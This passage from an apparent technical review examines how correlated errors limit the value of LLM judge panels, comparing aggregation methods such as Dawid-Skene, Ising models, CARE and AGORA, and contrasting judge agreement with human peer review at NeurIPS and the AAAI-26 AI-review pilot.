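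The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose errors would average out as well as the panel's do. The formula comes from survey statistics, where the same problem arises if people from one neighbourhood give similar answers. Suppose each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of judges has correlation r. The average of k judges' errors then has the variance

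$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With n independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For the nine judges on MNLI, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, about 2.6 here, so adding judges with the same average correlation could not take the panel past that. Five of the judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22. Lowering the correlation would help more than adding judges. At a correlation of 0.20, nine judges would be worth 3.5 effective votes.

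The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, although the real correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method that does not need this assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16. The other datasets also produced similar numbers:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
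| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

### The cost in accuracy

To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct, separately for clear, less clear and divisive items. Kohli then simulated nine votes at random from these rates and took the majority, 10,000 times for each item. On MNLI, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority.

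The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items. A panel of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 79% of the time if their mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels. The nine-judge panel's accuracy falls between these two figures, which is consistent with its effective number of judges.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels. In about half of these 51 cases, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than the rest, since the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

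The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four tests and came within 0.2 points of it on MNLI. Six of the nine judges each lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI, which rose when Kohli removed any one of them. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

You need labels to know which judge is best, and the best judge varies by task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. Someone without labels would have scored 4.5 points higher on MNLI, on average, by using the panel than by picking a judge at random.

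A panel's performance can also depend nearly entirely on one member. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of leading models looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. It scored 84.4 with five members and 84.7 with two, because GPT-5.4 largely determined the verdict whichever other models were on the panel.

### Mixing developers and changing the prompt

On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel. The best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that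 mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, which lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but the experiment did not examine the reasoning itself.

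### Weighting the votes

Kohli also tested whether weighting the judges unequally could recover the lost accuracy. Dawid-Skene, which infers each judge's error rates from the votes alone, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. This closed about 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, the best result of any method that was stable across datasets. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

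Weighting each judge by its accuracy on a separate set of labelled items added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three tests. A third method used labels to measure how the judges' errors overlapped and set the weights to reduce that overlap. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI it lowered accuracy to 86.2%.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. If this means that weighting can't recover much accuracy, it is inconsistent with the study's own figures. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench.

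The accuracy weights probably failed because they were nearly equal. If the nine judges' accuracies range from 70% to 84%, any five judges have a combined weight of at least 3.50 and any four have at most 3.36, so the weighted vote can never overturn the majority on a question with two options. The logarithmic formula in PRE would give a judge with 84% accuracy about twice the weight of one with 70%, but Kohli did not test it. The experiment therefore shows that mild reweighting does little, but provides less evidence about weights that differ sharply.

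### Ambiguous items

The majority label is a doubtful standard for many of these items. Nie and colleagues chose MNLI and SNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. One item describes a person gliding through the air at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement to judge is that the person is falling to safety. Of the 100 people, 50 thought the text implied this and 50 thought it left the matter open, so it makes little sense to call either answer an error.

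Nie and colleagues also had a new group give 100 labels to each of 200 items per dataset. The new majority matched the old one on 86% of the MNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 97% of the AlphaNLI items. The 94% predicted for nine independent judges on MNLI is higher than 100 people achieved, so the 22-point gap is probably too large. The panel falls 14 points short of the human 86%. The predictions for SNLI and AlphaNLI are slightly below the human figures, so they are more believable.

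Ambiguity explains only part of the correlation. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the most divisive third and 5 in the clearest. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. RewardBench has fixed correct answers, and its effective number was the lowest of all. (All nine judges also leaned towards the first answer in each RewardBench pair, which would give them some errors in common.)

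### Items that are hard for every judge

Errors can correlate just because some items are harder than others. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and each judge is wrong on 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Within each half, the judges err independently. Two judges are then both wrong on 1% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. If their errors were independent across all items, their average error rate of 30% would make that figure 9%. The correlation is 0.19, which gives a panel of nine such judges an effective number of only 3.6.

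Kohli tested whether item difficulty explains the correlation by shuffling each judge's errors among items that divided people to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people accounts for little of it. But the shuffling does not control for items that are easy for people and hard for every model. The study therefore can't distinguish a false belief that the models share from a question that each model gets wrong for its own reasons. Both make the panel's vote less reliable, but they would need different remedies.

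### How many people the judges are worth

Kohli estimates that human panels have an effective number of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice the judges' figures. But these panels were simulated by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool of 100, so any two simulated people are independent once the item is fixed. Real people may also share habits that lead them to the same mistakes, and random draws remove any such correlation.

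The simulation is more useful as an upper limit. Even ten labels produced without shared habits are worth only four to six votes on these items, because people's minority answers are concentrated on the ambiguous items. The nine judges are worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, which is still below that range but closer to it than to nine.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, measuring how closely a panel's votes reproduced the split among the 100 people. On MNLI, a single label drawn from the pool has an average squared error of about 0.454, and m labels have an error of 0.454/m. The 32 judges had an error of 0.197, so they reproduced the range of opinion about as well as 2.3 people. The figure was 3.8 people on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. The paper also matched the variety of the judges' deviations to that of random human labels, which put the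 same panels at 4.2 to 6.5 people. A panel can therefore err in many different ways and still represent human opinion poorly.

### Newer models and larger panels

Kohli's models, such as GPT-4o from 2024, are old by late 2026. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same three language datasets with 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from ten developers. These judges provided 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine. The results imply average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49. Some of the increase in correlation over Kohli's panel may come from having up to five models per developer.

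The majority vote beat the best single judge only on SNLI (86.5% against 85.3%). Again, the best judge on one task was not reliably good on another, since Grok 4.6 was the most accurate judge on AlphaNLI but the least accurate on MNLI. When the task was to decide whether online comments were toxic, a slightly different panel of 32 judges was worth 1.68 independent votes.

Limiting nine-judge panels to one model per developer made their errors hardly more varied than those of random panels. Choosing members by their errors worked better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with lower-ranked judges. The best swaps raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.7 to 2.7 points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so part of this gain may be luck.

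Two more studies applied the formula to other tasks. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three prompts, to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) used 13 open models to score chatbot answers.

| Panel | What the correlation compares | Average correlation | Effective number | Ceiling |
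|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges | Errors | 0.33–0.44 | 2.0–2.5 | 2.3–3.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 judges, language datasets | Errors | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 configurations | Errors | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Acharya and colleagues, 13 judges | Scores | 0.49–0.71 | 1.4–1.9 | 1.4–2.0 |
| Acharya and colleagues, 13 judges | Whether a score is close to the reference | 0.45–0.53 | 1.8–2.0 | 1.9–2.2 |

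The ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 for the 13 judges is misleading because it uses the correlation between their scores. Judges that all score perfectly also have a correlation of 1, which would make any number of them worth a single vote. The last row compares whether each judge's score fell within a set distance of the reference score, which is closer to a measure of shared error, and it still gives a ceiling of about two.

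Unlike Kohli's panel, the product panel did better than any of its members, agreeing with the final labels 95.0% of the time. But those labels partly depend on the panel. The product descriptions were machine-written and each came with a label, which Scarinci and colleagues accepted without human review when the panel's majority matched it. This happened for 89% of the products, and it favours the panel in any comparison with its members.

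An expert also audited 100 of the accepted verdicts on which all 21 configurations agreed, and overturned none. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. It is probably lower than the 9.1% on MNLI, because whether a text mentions a silver finish is a much clearer question. So a panel with an effective number of only two votes can still be accurate if each judge is usually right.

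In the opposite case, the judges are poor at the task. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something such as a web page. Sixteen votes from one judge were worth only as much as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

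### Judges of a different design

If language models share mistakes because they work alike, a judge that works differently might not share them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It compared them with fast, cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on work that people had already rated.

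Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven datasets. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on Jev's 84 errors and 86.5% of those on the Decider's. The researchers expected 50.3% and 47.9%, based on how often the judges gave such answers to other work with the same human rating. Larger models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often. Taking the median of the judges' ratings was never significantly more accurate than using the best judge alone.

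Some of these errors are debatable. Several people had rated the work in 72 of Jev's 84 cases, and in 62 of those the raters disagreed. The two designs may also have more in common than they seem. The Decider is a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and its training code uses a GPT-5.6 model to label some examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed how it trained Jev.

### A useful vote that leaves the effective number unchanged

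The effective number describes how well errors average out over all items, but a majority vote depends on the close calls, so a panel's accuracy can change when its effective number barely does. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, seven AI judges assessed 3,241 computer programs, and Shu (2026) replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The panel's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, while the effective number changed by only −0.04, which could be chance.

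Replacing one judge's vote with the test result can change the majority only when the judges split four to three. They split this way on 16% of the programs, where the replacement raised accuracy by 11.2 points on average. The gain was larger when the test result always replaced a vote from the majority side, which raised the panel's overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

Unlike most outside checks, the tests could never reject a correct program, because they were part of the full set of tests that defined correctness. Without any judges, these partial tests were right 87.6% of the time.

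## Correcting the weights for judges that err together

Suppose five judges vote pass or fail. Three of them always vote alike and are right 60% of the time. The other two are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the other judges'. The three always form a majority, so the majority vote is right only 60% of the time.

Weighting the judges by agreement gives more weight to the less accurate group. Each of the three judges that vote identically agrees with its two partners on every item and with each independent judge on 56% of items (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so its mean agreement is 0.78. Each independent judge agrees with each of the three on 56% of items and with the other independent judge on 68%, so its mean is 0.59. Dawid-Skene, which infers error rates from the votes, would treat the three judges' shared vote as the truth and estimate that the independent judges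 are right only 56% of the time.

If the three count as one vote, the panel is right 83% of the time. The two independent judges are both right on 64% of items. They split on another 32%, where the third vote decides and is right 60% of the time (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.832).

Weighting the judges by their scores on an exam marked by people, as in PRE, would also bring the panel's accuracy to 83%, because the logarithmic weights let the two accurate judges outvote the others whenever they agree. But the panel would be overconfident. When the two accurate judges disagree, a formula that treats the other three as independent gives the three's shared verdict a 77% chance of being right, but the true chance is 60%.

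### An Ising model of the links between judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes how judges' votes depend on each other with an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Each vote $J_j$ is 1 or 0. For a given true label, the probability of a whole set of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk} J_j J_k\Bigr)$$

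The number $h_j$ sets how readily judge j votes 1. The link $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together and negative if a 1 from one makes a 1 from the other less likely. Both numbers can depend on the true label. If every $W_{jk}$ is zero, the judges' votes are independent given the true label, as Dawid-Skene assumes.

By Bayes' rule, the evidence for label 1 over label 0 is then

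$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid J)}{P(0 \mid J)} = c + \sum_j u_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} v_{jk} J_j J_k$$

where $c$ is a constant, and $u_j$ and $v_{jk}$ are the differences in $h_j$ and $W_{jk}$ between the two labels. If the links are the same for both labels, every $v_{jk}$ is zero and the rule is an ordinary weighted vote, with weights that allow for the judges' overlap. If the links differ, particular pairs of votes also count as evidence.

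In the paper's example, the first and third of three judges tend to vote 1 together, and the second tends to vote the other way. On one item, the second and third vote 1 and the first votes 0. This pattern of votes occurs on 0.48% of items whose true label is 0 and 0.02% of those whose true label is 1, which gives a 96% probability that the label is 0. Multiplying the judges' separate voting rates, as if the judges voted independently, changes those figures to 0.23% and 7.02%, which gives a 97% probability that the label is 1.

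That combination of votes is rare, however. Over all eight combinations, the rule that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time, and the correct rule is right 86.2% of the time. The example is also odd because the first and third judges vote 1 far more often when the true label is 0.

The paper also proves that adding judges doesn't always make up for wrongly assuming that they err independently. Suppose a large panel looks for toxic comments. On each harmless comment, about 35% of the judges vote "toxic". On 70% of the toxic comments, 90% of the judges vote "toxic". On the other 30%, 90% vote "harmless", perhaps because they all miss the same slang. Each judge is then right about two thirds of the time on both kinds of comment.

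Harmless comments get "toxic" votes from about 35% of the panel, so a comment that gets only 10% is toxic. A method that assumes the judges err independently classifies it as harmless. If half of all comments are toxic, this method is wrong on 15% of comments however large the panel is, while the correct rule's error rate falls towards zero as the panel grows.

The proof compares the two rules assuming the true probabilities are known. Without labels, a program would have to infer from the votes that comments with near-unanimous "harmless" verdicts are toxic. The paper does not establish when its fitting procedure, which resembles Dawid-Skene's, can do this.

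In the experiments, six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, decided whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether news summaries were accurate. The researchers fitted the models without labels and measured accuracy on other items:

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted votes, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
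| Ising model, same links for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different links | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains are large, and the third row shows that better weights alone produced much of them. But the main comparison leaves out the best single judge, so a panel could improve this much and still do worse than one of its members.

The full model also needs plenty of data. For six judges it has 43 numbers to estimate, compared with 13 for Dawid-Skene. These are six voting tendencies and 15 links for each of the two labels, plus one number for the share of items with each label. For nine judges it has 91. The researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task.

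### CARE and hidden common causes

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the hidden causes that make judges err together. In a simple version, judge j's score is

$$s_j = a_j Q + b_j C + \text{noise}$$

where Q is the answer's quality and C is a confounder, something other than quality that sways several judges, such as length. The program sees only the scores. For numerical scores, it works in three steps:

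1. Measure how strongly each pair of judges' scores move together when the other judges' scores stay fixed.
2. Split these links into direct ones between a few pairs of judges and broad patterns across many judges, which suggest hidden causes.
3. Treat the strongest broad pattern as quality, and weight each judge by how closely its scores follow it.

The last step relies on quality influencing the judges as a group more strongly than any confounder does. If length has the strongest influence, CARE will reward length. In the five-judge example, the strongest pattern is the agreement among the three judges that always vote alike. CARE would therefore favour them unless the second step had already explained their agreement by direct links. When quality may not be the strongest influence, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small human anchor to identify the quality pattern.

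A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles binary labels. It sorts the judges into three groups, with no strong direct links between the groups. It then uses the joint pattern of the groups' scores to distinguish four types of item: good or bad, each with or without the confounder.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. CARE had the lowest error of the methods they compared on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest error reduction they report, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on a set of rated chatbot answers. Compared with a plain average, CARE reduced error by 9% on that dataset and by about 15% across the six.

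CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six datasets with binary labels, by 1 to 13 percentage points. The version for numerical scores did worse than the plain average on three of the six, once by 9 points. Somebody without labels might not know which version to trust.

CARE can also help when most judges make the same mistake. Majority voting accepted the empty answer "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. It still accepted the bare word "Solution" 37% of the time, compared with 56% for majority voting.

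### AGORA, which assumes independence

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, addresses a different problem: estimating how reliable each judge is from only a few dozen or a few hundred items. AGORA assumes that judges' ratings are independent once an item's quality is known. The probability that judge i gives an item of quality $\theta$ a rating of at least k is

$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i\theta-\beta_{ik})}}$$

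A reliable judge has a large $\alpha_i$, so its ratings rise sharply with quality, and a lenient judge has low thresholds $\beta_{ik}$. A judge's influence grows roughly with $\alpha_i^2$, so a judge that rates at random has almost no influence.

On a five-point scale, this method takes five numbers per judge. Dawid-Skene takes 20, because it treats the ratings as unordered categories. Ahn proves that when both models are correct, Dawid-Skene needs at least as many items as this method to reach the same accuracy, and almost always more if the scale has between three and ten points. In Ahn's calculated examples, it needs about 3.6 times as many on a three-point scale and 12 times as many on a five-point scale. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the two methods need the same number.

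Ahn tested the methods on 100 random panels of five judges, drawn from ten models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows each method's correlation with human ratings of news summaries (SummEval), dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22), using either 50 items or the whole dataset.

| | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
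|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Agreement weights | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.448 | 0.436 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| CARE | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.436 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA did best throughout, but its lead over Dawid-Skene shrank from about 0.03 with 50 items to between 0.001 and 0.012 on the full datasets. CARE did little better than the plain average on the full datasets and no better on the small samples. Ahn ran CARE with its default settings and only five judges. A panel that small provides less information for separating quality from hidden causes than the larger panels in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

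Weighting judges by agreement beat the plain average in every column. Ahn's theory explains why. It defines a judge's reliability as the correlation between its ratings and true quality. If judges are independent given the quality, the correlation between two judges' ratings is the product of their reliabilities. In a panel with reliabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the least reliable judge has an average correlation of 0.26 with the others, and the most reliable has 0.44. Agreement ranks these judges correctly because their ratings have only quality in common. Agreement fails in the five-judge example because three of the judges also share something other than quality.

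Ahn checked this assumption on the panels with two models from the same family. AGORA beat the plain average on 96% of these panels, but this is a weak test because a plain average also counts shared mistakes twice. Models from different families share many mistakes too. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share.

### A veto for four judges out of fourteen

A simpler fix is to drop majority rule. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each comment was valid. People had checked the comments from six of the models and found that 86.5% to 95.4% of the comments from each of these models were valid. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of valid comments but less than 25% of invalid ones.

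The researchers estimated the share of each model's comments that was valid. With a majority vote, the largest error for any of the six models was 14.8 percentage points, much of it because missing verdicts counted against a comment. Recovering most of these verdicts reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. When the researchers instead rejected any comment that at least four judges called invalid, it fell to 2.8 points.

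The 2.8 points are the error in a model's overall score, not the share of comments that the panel misjudged. The veto caught only 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and it rejected 4.5% of valid ones. If 93% of a model's comments are valid, these mistakes nearly cancel out in its score, because the panel wrongly rejects about 4.2% of all the model's comments and wrongly accepts about 4.8%. At the same rates, a model with only 80% valid comments would score about 90%.

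Jain and colleagues also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four and measured its error on the same six models. No threshold could have caught every invalid comment, because about a quarter of them were missed by all 14 judges.

### A correction fitted to human labels

Jain and colleagues' second method corrects the scores directly. If a share $g$ of a model's comments is valid, and a judge accepts a share $v^+$ of valid comments and rejects a share $v^-$ of invalid ones, the share of comments it accepts is

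$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. If it accepts 92% of a new model's comments, solving for $g$ gives an estimate that about 81% are valid. Because the judge is so lenient, an error of one point in $P$ changes this estimate by almost five points, so the method combines all 14 judges. It finds the values of $g$, $v^+$ and $v^-$ that best fit the 196 acceptance rates (14 judges for each of 14 models), while keeping them close to the human labels where these exist.

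Without labels, the correction's largest error was 15.8 points, worse than majority voting. With one fully labelled model, it did about as well as the veto. With five, its error averaged 1.2 points over six trials, each of which tested the one model left out. The veto's 2.8 points is the largest error among six models, so comparing the two figures overstates the correction's advantage.

The method uses only how often each judge accepts comments, so its results don't depend on whether the judges err on the same ones. For the same reason, it can't identify which comments are bad. It also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, although Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

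The human anchor is also fairly large. Five labelled models provide about 5,000 comments, and labelling five models' outputs took about 200 hours. Labelling about 300 of a new model's own comments would give a similar average error, so the correction saves work only for a team that evaluates many models.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed to measure that model's performance. The judge assesses many answers, and people label some of them to correct its average. If the judge's verdicts are free, this method can save a fraction $\rho^2$ of the labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

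Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time, and a judge correctly grades 80% of the model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.26, so 735 human labels plus the judge's verdicts are as informative as 1,000 human labels alone. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than their theoretical limit suggests.

Shared mistakes further reduce the number of labels a judge saves. If a judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the model it evaluates on yes-or-no questions, it accepts every answer. Its verdicts then don't help identify the wrong answers, so it saves no labels.

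### Why reweighting recovered so little for Kohli

Kohli found that Dawid-Skene and accuracy weights recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that nine judges had lost by erring together. At best, these weights removed about 7% of the panel's errors, while the full Ising model removed between 20% and 50% of the errors that equal votes made. How the researchers measured the gains can't explain a difference this large.

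One reason is that both of Kohli's methods assume that judges err independently. In the Ising experiments, weights based on that assumption also added only one to three points, and most of the improvement came from modelling the links between judges. Kohli's results are therefore good evidence against those two methods, but not against every way of weighting judges. Running CARE and the Ising model on Kohli's votes would directly test whether methods that account for shared errors do better.

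The benefit of weighting also depends on how much the judges differ in reliability. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, so weighting them by accuracy could hardly change the result. Ahn proves that when judges are independent and differ only slightly in reliability, the advantage of ideal weights over a plain average grows with the square of the spread in reliability, so doubling the spread quadruples the possible gain. The models in CARE's panels ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so their reliability probably varied more than that of Kohli's judges.

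Many of Kohli's items were also ambiguous, which limits what any weighting can recover. The Ising experiments included half-toxic comments too, but their summaries contained planted factual errors, which give a clearer standard of correctness. Ambiguity can't fully explain why accuracy weights failed to help, since they also failed on RewardBench, where the correct answers are fixed.

Kohli's best single judge beat the panel on three of four tests. Ahn's results favour panels more. On the full datasets, AGORA's random panels averaged 0.568, 0.729 and 0.439, while Gemma 4 31B, the best of the ten candidates, scored 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432. Weighting can therefore match or slightly beat the best judge without needing labels to identify which judge is best, at least when the judges differ enough.

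### Why votes alone cannot reveal shared mistakes

Measuring how much judges' errors overlap normally takes an answer key. When there is none, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* suggests estimating the labels and then checking whether the judges still agree more than those labels explain. But the estimated labels come from the judges' votes, so a large group of judges that err together can bias the estimates towards their mistakes.

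With three judges and two labels, Dawid-Skene can often fit the votes perfectly even when the judges share mistakes, so checking the fit may not reveal those mistakes. The votes have eight possible combinations, but their frequencies must sum to one, so only seven can vary freely. Dawid-Skene also has seven parameters to adjust.

Adding judges makes it possible to detect a problem, but not always to identify it. The votes in the five-judge example also fit a second explanation exactly: the three judges that vote alike are always right, and the other two are each right 56% of the time and tend to err together. The two judges' errors would have a correlation of 0.35, which is ordinary for AI judges and close to the averages that Kohli measured. If the first explanation is true, the panel should follow the two judges when they agree, but if the second is true, it should follow the three.

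Human labels on ten of the items where the two judges agree with each other against the three would almost certainly show which explanation is correct. These items make up 28% of the total. The two judges are right on 91% of them under the first explanation and on none of them under the second.

If people labelled only the disputed items, they would miss the mistakes that all five judges make, which occur on 1.6% of items under the first explanation. To find these mistakes, people also have to label a random sample of the items on which all the judges agree.

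## How human peer review compares

Most ways of correcting for shared mistakes depend on human labels at some point, but people also make mistakes and disagree with each other. Scientific peer review is a good place to see how much, because several experts assess the same paper. One large conference has twice tested how much a paper's outcome depends on which experts review it.

### Two committees for the same paper

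Computer science conferences publish research much as journals do in other fields. Reviewers score each submission, and an area chair, a more senior researcher, weighs their reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested this process in 2014 and 2021 by having two independent committees judge the same 10% or so of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) compares the committees' disagreement with the disagreement expected if both accepted papers at random.

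| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa, calculated from the two rows above | 0.31 | 0.34 |

In 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. Each committee rejected most papers, so they agreed on many rejections. But when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only about 15% of the time. Random decisions would have raised the first figure to about 77%. The analysis suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary.

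These experiments measure noise but not bias that both committees share. The committees came from the same field, so if both overrated a fashionable topic, they would appear consistent. Later citations provide a rough outside check. Review scores had no correlation with citations among the papers accepted in 2014, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, although accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

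Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, estimated how often individual reviewers agree, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025. They took pairs of papers from the same conference and checked whether the reviewers listed in one position, such as second, favoured the same paper as the reviewers listed in another. The two sets of reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

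This figure probably understates how consistent reviewers are, because the two papers being compared usually have different second reviewers. The worse paper can score higher if its reviewer is more generous, even if both reviewers would have preferred the better one.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the agreement rate and the correlation r between two reviewers' scores for the same paper are related by

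$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Agreement of 61% therefore corresponds to a correlation, r, of about 0.34. The average of three reviewers' scores would have a correlation of 3r / (1 + 2r) = 0.61 with the average of three others, and with six reviewers on each side it would be 0.76. More reviewers would make decisions less arbitrary, but they would not remove a bias that the whole field shares.

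### The AAAI-26 pilot

Submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the committee grew to over 28,000 people. The organisers also tried adding an AI reviewer. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 main-track papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review. An OpenAI model wrote all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 each, and OpenAI covered the computing costs.

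The system worked in stages:

1. Software converted each paper to text, and the model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, one after another. It could run code to check the evaluations and the mathematics, and search the web for related work.
3. It combined its findings into a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims and misreadings, and revised it.
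4. An automated critic checked the final review, and a person inspected the serious problems that it flagged.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and people made all the decisions.

Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Committee members who rated an AI review answered three questions about how it compared with human work:

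| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It missed points that a person would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed the respondent's evaluation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

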